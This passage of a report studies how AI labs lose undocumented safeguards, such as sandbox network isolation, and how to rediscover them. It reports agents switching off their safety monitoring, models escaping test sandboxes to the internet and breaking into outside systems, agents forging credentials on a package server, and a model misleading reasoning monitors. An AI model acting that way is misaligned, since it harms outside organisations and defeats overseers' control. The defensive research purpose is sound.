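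Retention rates don't count staff who move to other work within a company, and these moves can involve many people. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company, and that DeepMind moved most of the original authors to other work in the year to July 2026. Anthropic's retention rate would also leave out its transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, although each of them presumably left some system to a colleague.

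Little of this is specific to safety, where the public record consists mostly of individual resignations. In February 2026, safety researchers quit both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

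These cases can't be turned into a rate. Zeki's published figures do not separate safety staff from other researchers, and its sample excludes executives. The resignations that make the news may also be the wrong ones to count, because a researcher who leaves with a public warning was not necessarily maintaining any configuration. An engineer who has maintained a sandbox's network for three years can leave without anyone outside the company noticing.

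### What incident reports leave out

None of the public accounts from AI laboratories described above lists a staff departure or handover as a cause. In two of them, those involving Irregular's test machines and OpenAI's package server, knowledge did not reach the people who needed it even though, as far as the accounts show, nobody had left.

Incident reports offer some evidence that departures are not the main problem, but it is weak because the reports are poorly suited to detecting the role of departures. An investigator works back from the failure to the change that caused it. The saved history shows who made the change, but not which former colleague would have objected to it. To find that colleague, who may have left two years before the failure, the investigator would have to ask who used to understand the setting, and nobody keeps a list of people who understood an unrecorded safeguard.

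Many engineering teams also write "blameless" reports, which leave individuals out so that staff will speak openly. These reports therefore tend to omit that somebody had left. A company may also be reluctant to publish that its safety depended on one former employee, especially when it is competing for staff or about to sell shares. Former employees, by contrast, have an incentive to say that things went wrong after they left, because it makes them look good.

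In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), a case study at a national space research centre, six of ten participants said that people joined and left teams so often that lessons from past failures were lost. Senior engineers lacked the time to write down what they had learned, and colleagues struggled to find what they did write because it was spread across several systems. A study of ten people at one institution can't establish how common this is, but it suggests that a laboratory cannot rely on busy experts to document everything before they leave.

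### AI agents as maintainers

Laboratories now also give maintenance work to AI agents. An agent doesn't resign, but it does forget. What it knows comes from three places:

- **Training.** The model's numbers stay fixed once training ends. It will know how routing tables work in general, but usually nothing about this laboratory's cluster.
- **The current task.** While it works, the agent can use its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its commands. When the task ends, the next agent starts without them.
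- **Saved notes.** An agent can write to a memory file, a decision record or the description of a change, and a later agent can read it.

Without notes, every task begins with a newcomer who has only the repository, which Naur thought was not enough to maintain a program well.

A laboratory can keep the full transcript of an agent's work, including its reasoning, whereas a departing engineer leaves only what she wrote down. Suppose an agent fixing a disk fault notices that the missing route confines the agents under test, then continues the repair without adding this to a decision record. Somebody could still find the observation in the transcript later. An agent can also read every old record before each change, which few engineers have the patience to do.

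If a laboratory uses AI agents to maintain its infrastructure, switching to a new model replaces them all at once. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so one copy's approval of another's change is a weaker check than a second person's approval.

The effect on human staff may be larger. SignalFire's 2026 report notes that new engineers used to spend their first 12 to 18 months on routine tests and debugging while they learned live systems under a mentor. The 12 large technology companies have automated this kind of work, and their entry-level hiring has fallen by about 65% since 2019. The report adds that one capable engineer can now own a whole product. Among the AI laboratories, only DeepMind and Meta's AI group belong to these companies. But a laboratory that followed their example could have very low turnover and still have a truck factor of one.

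Organizations can lose safeguards for reasons other than forgotten knowledge. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had considered whether to keep their safety monitoring and then switched it off (TechSpot, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails*, 2026). Better documentation would not have prevented this if the agents already knew what they were removing.

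### Data that would settle the question

Incident reports would be much more useful if they recorded who had set up or understood the failed safeguard, whether that person had left or changed teams before the failure, and if so, how long before. They should also record whether the setting was in code and whether any rule or decision record covered it.

These facts mean little without the same facts about safeguards that survived. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 known safeguards, 40 fail in a year, and the original owner had left in 24 of the 40 cases. As the table shows, this may not be strong evidence that departures make safeguards fail, because the owners of many surviving safeguards may also have left.

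| Safeguards whose owner had left | Failure rate, owner gone | Failure rate, owner present |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 24 of 600 (4%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| 300 of 1,000 | 24 of 300 (8%) | 16 of 700 (2.3%) |

Departures make no difference to the failure rate in the first row but more than triple it in the second. The situation in the first row is quite possible at a laboratory where half the staff arrived within the past year.

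The laboratory could then divide the safeguards again by whether a rule enforces them. Where a rule exists, the gap between the two failure rates should disappear if code holds the knowledge that matters, but much of it should remain if Naur was right. People may still have left because a system already had problems, so sudden absences for unrelated reasons, such as illness, would be a fairer test than resignations.

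A list of known safeguards can't include unrecorded ones. A laboratory could instead save a monthly list of everything each cluster can reach, without deciding which entries matter. After a year, it could check whether the lists had changed more for clusters whose builders had left than for the others.

Agents are easier to study because an experiment can run in days. Researchers could hide the same safeguards in many copies of a codebase, include decision records explaining them in half the copies, and ask agents and engineers who are new to the code to tidy it up. Comparing how many safeguards remained would show how much the records helped, and whether they helped agents or people more.

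## Whether an unlisted safeguard can be found before it is lost

Testing a stated property, such as "no test machine can reach the internet", takes little effort. It is much harder to find an unstated one, because any cluster has thousands of properties and only a few of them matter for safety.

### Probing a stated property

A *live probe* is a small program that attempts, on the running system, something that should be impossible. The nightly test in record 47 could be as short as this:

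```
import socket, sys

OUTSIDE = ("203.0.113.10", 443)  # a server the laboratory runs on the internet

try:
    socket.create_connection(OUTSIDE, timeout=5).close()
except OSError:
    sys.exit(0)                  # no connection, as intended
sys.exit("ALARM: the test cluster reached the internet")
```

The script passes whenever the connection fails, so every cluster looks closed if the outside server is down. The laboratory should therefore also run the script on an office computer with internet access, where it must raise the alarm. On the clusters, the laboratory should run the script inside the agents' own containers, because an administrator's account may have different permissions. The script tries only one kind of connection, so another probe should test the indirect path by having the package server fetch a file from the outside server.

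A probe tests the real network, so it also catches changes made by hand and descriptions that were never true. Irregular's test machines, which the prompts described as offline, would probably have failed it at once. Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run and, according to Anthropic, reached the internet at about the 30th. A nightly probe could easily run too late to prevent that, so a laboratory should probe immediately before each evaluation and throughout it.

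### Comparing behaviour before and after a change

A *characterisation test* records what a system does now and fails if a later change makes it do something else. The programmer Michael Feathers popularised the term in 2004, in a book about changing old code that lacks tests. The tester doesn't need to know which results are correct. She runs the system on a set of inputs, saves the outputs, makes the change, runs it again and decides what to do about each difference.

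For a network, the output could be a list of which machines can reach which destinations. Suppose the platform team makes such a list before and after it standardises the laboratory's clusters. One line for the agents' cluster would change from "internet: unreachable" to "internet: reachable". Comparing the lists would reveal this change even if nobody had ever thought of the missing route as a protection.

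In *Config2Spec*, Birkner, Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues (2019) describe a tool they built to derive a network's specification from its routers' configuration files. They observe that network operators often don't know this specification. One operator told them that people forget short-term fixes, which then persist long after the engineer responsible has left. The tool starts with every possible statement of four kinds, including *isolation*, which means that traffic from a given router cannot reach a given part of the network. It discards statements that fail in sampled situations, then proves or refutes the rest. It often finished within an hour, and within 13.7 hours for networks of more than 150 routers.

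The list can also show how fragile a protection is. In the paper's example of a five-router network, a filter between routers 5 and 2 isolates router 5 from a group of machines attached to router 1, but only while traffic takes its usual path. In two of the eight situations with at most one broken link, traffic goes around the filter and reaches those machines. A laboratory could run the tool once assuming no broken links and once allowing for one. Any isolation that appears only in the first list can be lost if a single link breaks.

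In a later article with the same title, Birkner (2021) suggests comparing the lists for the current and proposed configurations before deploying a change. This would suit the cluster well, but the tool covers only how routers forward traffic, so it would miss a package server that fetches files from the internet for an agent.

The comparison also needs a reader who understands it. With 200 clusters and 200 destinations, there are 40,000 pairs. If a refactoring changes 300 of them, a busy engineer may accept all the differences at once. She would do better to start with pairs that were isolated before and are now connected, particularly on machines that run agents.

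*TTrace* (2025) applies a similar comparison to training. Its system compares intermediate results from training spread over many chips with those from a trusted version on a single device. It has to separate errors from the small rounding differences that are normal when many chips share a calculation. The system detected 14 silent bugs in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework, including three that were previously unknown.

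TTrace needs a version that people trust, whereas an ordinary characterisation test treats as correct whatever the system did when somebody recorded the test. If reward code could already read the chain of thought at that point, the test would pass while the leak continued and might fail when an engineer fixed it.

### Inferring invariants from runs

Software can also propose invariants by watching a program work. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, presented a tool for this called Daikon. It works in five steps:

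1. It adds code that records the values of variables, for example whenever a procedure starts and ends.
2. It runs the program on many inputs.
3. It generates candidate statements, such as "x is never zero" or "x is less than y".
4. It drops each candidate at the first counterexample.
5. It estimates how likely each survivor was to hold by chance, and reports only the unlikely ones.

Suppose x could take any of r values with equal probability, zero among them, and the tool has seen s samples without a zero. The probability of this happening by chance is

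(1 − 1/r)^s

If x has 200 equally likely values, the probability that zero never appears by chance is about 61% in 100 samples and 0.7% in 1,000. With a 1% limit on this probability, as in the paper, Daikon would report "x is never zero" only after 1,000 samples. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much lower limit for real use, because a tool that checks millions of candidates at 1% could report thousands of coincidences.

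Researchers first tried Daikon on small textbook programs, including one that adds up a list of numbers. It found all the invariants the textbook stated for this program, plus an essential one the textbook had left out. It also reported that every list had between 7 and 13 entries, which was true only because the researchers had generated lists of those lengths. Daikon no longer reported this when they used different inputs.

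A harder trial involved a 563-line program without comments. Two programmers had to add a feature, using invariants that Daikon had inferred from 100 of the program's 5,542 test cases. They believed a certain loop always ran, but one invariant suggested that it might not. When they looked at the relevant runs, they found a bug that had apparently gone unnoticed despite all 5,542 tests. After the change, most invariants elsewhere in the program were the same as before, which helped confirm that the programmers had broken nothing. Ernst and colleagues concede that careful reading and other standard techniques could have revealed everything Daikon did.

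On the speed-testing cluster, a tool like Daikon could report "successful outside connections = 0". While the cluster ran speed tests, this would have meant as little as the lists of 7 to 13 entries, because no job tried to connect. Once agents use the cluster and repeatedly try to connect, the same result suggests that something is stopping them. A laboratory could therefore search its logs for actions that programs often attempt but never complete, and ask what prevents each one. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago would have stood out in such a search. The search would still miss a safeguard against something no program has tried yet.

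*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to machine learning. Its tool, TrainCheck, learns rules from example programs that work correctly, including the conditions under which each rule applies, and then checks them during a new training run. One case came from the language model BLOOM, which was trained on 384 chips in 2022. Some layers were copied across several chips, and the copies should have stayed identical. A library bug made them drift apart for 10 days while the usual measures of progress looked normal. TrainCheck learned that such copies must match by analyzing an example program that used different code to update its model. In a small reproduction, it caught the fault one training step after the bug took effect.

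The researchers reproduced 20 real errors. TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step, while detectors that watched overall measures such as accuracy caught two. TrainCheck's false positive rate was below 2% when it had learned from five or six programs. In a March talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) still described coarse and noisy measures as current practice.

These results are good evidence that software can discover useful rules nobody wrote down, but the rules concerned whether training worked correctly. Six example programs produced about 3,000 of them, far too many to check all the time, so the researchers kept 100, favouring rules about parts of the software that were less tested or more likely to change. Someone shortening a list of rules about a cluster would have no particular reason to keep "outside connections = 0". TrainCheck also depends on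 the examples it is given. Only one of 15 tutorials for one library used a certain type of model, so TrainCheck seldom inferred the rule it needed to catch an error in that type when the tutorials were chosen at random.

Learning from examples can even work against an unusual safeguard. In *Concord*, Beckett, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they deployed in a cloud configuration service. It learns checks from existing network configurations and flags new or changed configurations that violate them. This would work for many ordinary mistakes. But if 199 clusters have an internet route and one does not, software that learns what is normal might report the missing route as an error, and a conscientious engineer would then add it.

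### Removing a part on purpose

Engineers sometimes deliberately break part of a system to see how the rest responds, a practice called *fault injection*. They can look for safeguards in a similar way, by copying the system, removing one setting and checking whether anything harmful has become possible. For instance, removing OpenSSL's essential line from a copy and generating 100,000 keys would have produced duplicates almost immediately.

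Testing settings one at a time is manageable. With ten minutes of tests per setting, a cluster with 1,000 settings would take about 167 hours of machine time, or a week. But safeguards often overlap. If a firewall and a missing route both block internet access, undoing either one alone leaves access blocked, so both look unnecessary. Testing every pair would require 499,500 trials, which would take about nine and a half years on one copy of the cluster or about five weeks on 100 copies.

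Missing settings are a further difficulty. When the safeguard is a missing route, an engineer can remove it only by adding a route, and unlike the settings already in a file, the possible additions are unlimited. A practical list would contain only the settings that the laboratory's other clusters have and this one lacks, as in the handover exercise.

An experiment of this kind also reveals only the harms its tests measure, so a hazard analysis has to come first to identify which harms to test for. The copy of the cluster must contain no real credentials and have no path to real systems. Removing a safeguard from the live cluster to find out what it does would create the danger that the experiment is supposed to prevent.

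Anthropic has used the same logic to measure how much protection a written limit gives. It replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's transcript from points near the model's harmful actions, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before the action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The replays began in the middle of an attack, so a limit might work better at the start of a task. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on instructions if the network fails.

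### AI agents as testers

An AI agent can invent new ways to try to break a security invariant, whereas a script only repeats the ones its author thought of. In its August report, OpenAI called it vital for organisations to have their own AI agents continuously try to break their key invariants, because unrelated changes can combine to break one.

OpenAI's testing of its research infrastructure was still partly a plan when the company published it. The company had used its own models to look for weaknesses, and its existing security staff were carrying out initial assessments. It was still developing tools for regular testing, and described more autonomous, continuous testing as work under way. It was also adding automated probes and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

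The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence that agents can find routes their overseers missed. An agent first tried to get online through the package server on 8 May and failed, but other agents succeeded within three weeks. In June, agents obtained administrator rights by sending a forged credential to an outdated part of the server. A fixed script would probably have missed both routes.

OpenAI's data also suggest how to design such tests. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents joined in more often when they could reason for longer. A laboratory that tested its sandbox with short, solvable tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that agents leave it alone. Anthropic has since added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

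Most of this concerns invariants that somebody has already stated. Agents could also help find unrecorded safeguards if they reported what stopped each failed attempt. For example, an agent on the running cluster would report that the machine had no route to the internet. An engineer would then look for a record of this protection, find none, and write one. This is only a suggestion, and one weakness is that an agent reports only the barrier it hits, not any others behind it. To find those, somebody would have to remove the first barrier on a copy of the cluster and let the agent continue.

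An agent good enough to test a sandbox may also escape it, so the tests need a separate enclosure and people who can stop them quickly. A failed attack by the agent is weaker evidence than a failed connection in a probe, because a later model may get past the same defences.

### Searching past runs

Records of past runs can reveal a safeguard that has already failed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, all from cybersecurity evaluations in which its staff believed Claude could have obtained internet access. To publish quickly, they relied on an AI agent for the search, and they missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

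SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes another configuration fault in that run. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had made its practice target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to quit the task, but a flaw in the evaluation prevented it. It then went online and gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system. A working way to quit might have prevented the intrusion, although the evaluation's designers may never have thought of it as a safeguard.

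The later search covered 481 million transcripts and didn't depend on staff knowing which environments were online. It included reinforcement learning, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of agents that other agents had started. A simple scan for signs such as public network addresses narrowed the transcripts to about 1.9%, which Claude reviewed, finding no further incident as serious.

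Searching agent transcripts is a good way to find faults that nobody has listed, because it starts from what agents did rather than how people believed they had configured the machines. It is also slow and expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* doubts that many other developers could run such a search, and notes that an incident from January was not found until August. The search also can't find a route that no agent has used yet.

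A search can also rely too much on what a model writes. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents, those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. Network logs would be a useful second source, since they record where a connection went regardless of the model's reasoning.

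### Sampling for exposed reasoning

How many past episodes a laboratory has to read depends on how common the fault is. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* proposes a simple audit for leaks of the chain of thought, which is to take 100 random episodes and read exactly what the reward code received. At Claude Mythos Preview's rate of 8%, the chance that such a sample includes at least one affected episode is

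1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 0.9998, or more than 99.9%.

The earlier leak, in Claude Opus 4.6, affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, the same audit would have a chance of only

1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

The auditor would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance.

Random sampling is inefficient if a fault is concentrated in particular stages of training or kinds of task. The earlier leak was mostly near the end of training. If all the affected episodes had been in the last 1% of training, up to 1% of the episodes there would have been affected, and a sample of 100 of them would have had up to a 63% chance of including one. The 8% leak was confined to three kinds of task, so checking a few episodes from every training environment would also have been sensible.

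A reviewer may miss an affected episode even when it is in the sample, because someone checking whether scores are fair may read straight past the reasoning. If she had a one in ten chance of noticing each affected episode, an audit of 100 episodes at the 8% rate would catch at least one about 55% of the time. Redwood Research also points out that somebody must tell the reviewer that the reward code should never receive this text.

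The post also proposes a test that needs no reader and could cover many more episodes:

1. Take a finished episode and its reward.
2. Change only the reasoning text, for example by adding a plan to cheat. Leave the actions and the final answer as they were.
3. Score the altered episode with the same reward code.
4. Compare the two rewards. If the code always gives the same score to the same input, any difference shows that it can read the reasoning.

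When a language model does the scoring, its scores may vary even for identical input, so the tester has to score each version several times. If single scores typically vary by 0.1 and she takes 25 of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.03. She could then detect an effect of 0.1 but not one of 0.02.

If the reward stays the same when the reasoning is altered, the reward code may still have received the reasoning and given it no weight in that case. Anthropic's rule forbids access to the reasoning, so a more direct check would put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code receives. Neither check covers a model that does some of its reasoning in its final answer, which the reward code is supposed to read.

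Redwood Research, speculating from outside the company, guesses that one person should have been able to notice the 8% leak in the earlier models in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of weeks. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month to repair a wider set of problems. But the test takes little work, and it would have been worth running before Anthropic trained Mythos Preview.

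### Practices and cases

The table below shows which practices would probably have caught each fault. These are this report's own judgements, based on public accounts and untested. They assume the laboratory used each practice competently and somebody read the result. "Late" means the practice would have found the fault only after the first harmful behaviour.

| Case | Comparison before and after a change | Probe of a stated property | Invariants learned from runs | AI agents as testers | Search of past runs |
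|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: reversed reward | Probably | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps | Late |
| Claude Opus 4: missing dataset | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps |
| Grok: deprecated code | Probably | Perhaps | Perhaps | Probably | Late |
| Claude Mythos Preview: exposed reasoning | Perhaps | Probably | No | Perhaps | Probably |
| Irregular: machines online | No | Probably | No | Probably | Late |
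| OpenAI: package server | No | Perhaps | No | Probably | Late, but before the July break-in |
| Hypothetical cluster: missing route | Probably | Only after someone states it | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Comparisons would have been of little help with Irregular's machines or OpenAI's package server, because neither company reports a change that removed an earlier protection. Probes are effective in most of the real cases because people had intended those safeguards and could have said what to test. The table omits controlled removal because in the six real cases the protection had already failed or had never worked.

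The public cases therefore provide more evidence about testing stated properties than about discovering unstated ones. A trial could measure discovery directly. An engineer would build 40 copies of a test cluster, each with five undocumented protections, some of which are settings and others things the cluster lacks. Separate groups would look for these protections using hazard analysis, reachability lists, or AI agents. After a week, other engineers would begin applying a year's worth of ordinary changes while the searches continued. The important result would be the share of protections each group named before a change removed them, along with the hours it spent and the number of harmless settings it reported as safeguards.

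Planted protections may be easier to find than natural ones, so a laboratory should also have two teams search the same real system without talking to each other. Suppose one team finds 30 unrecorded safeguards, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

30 × 20 / 12 = 50

Together, the teams have found 38 different safeguards. Capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, suggests that about 12 more remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some safeguards are hard for everyone to see, and the missing route could easily be one of those.
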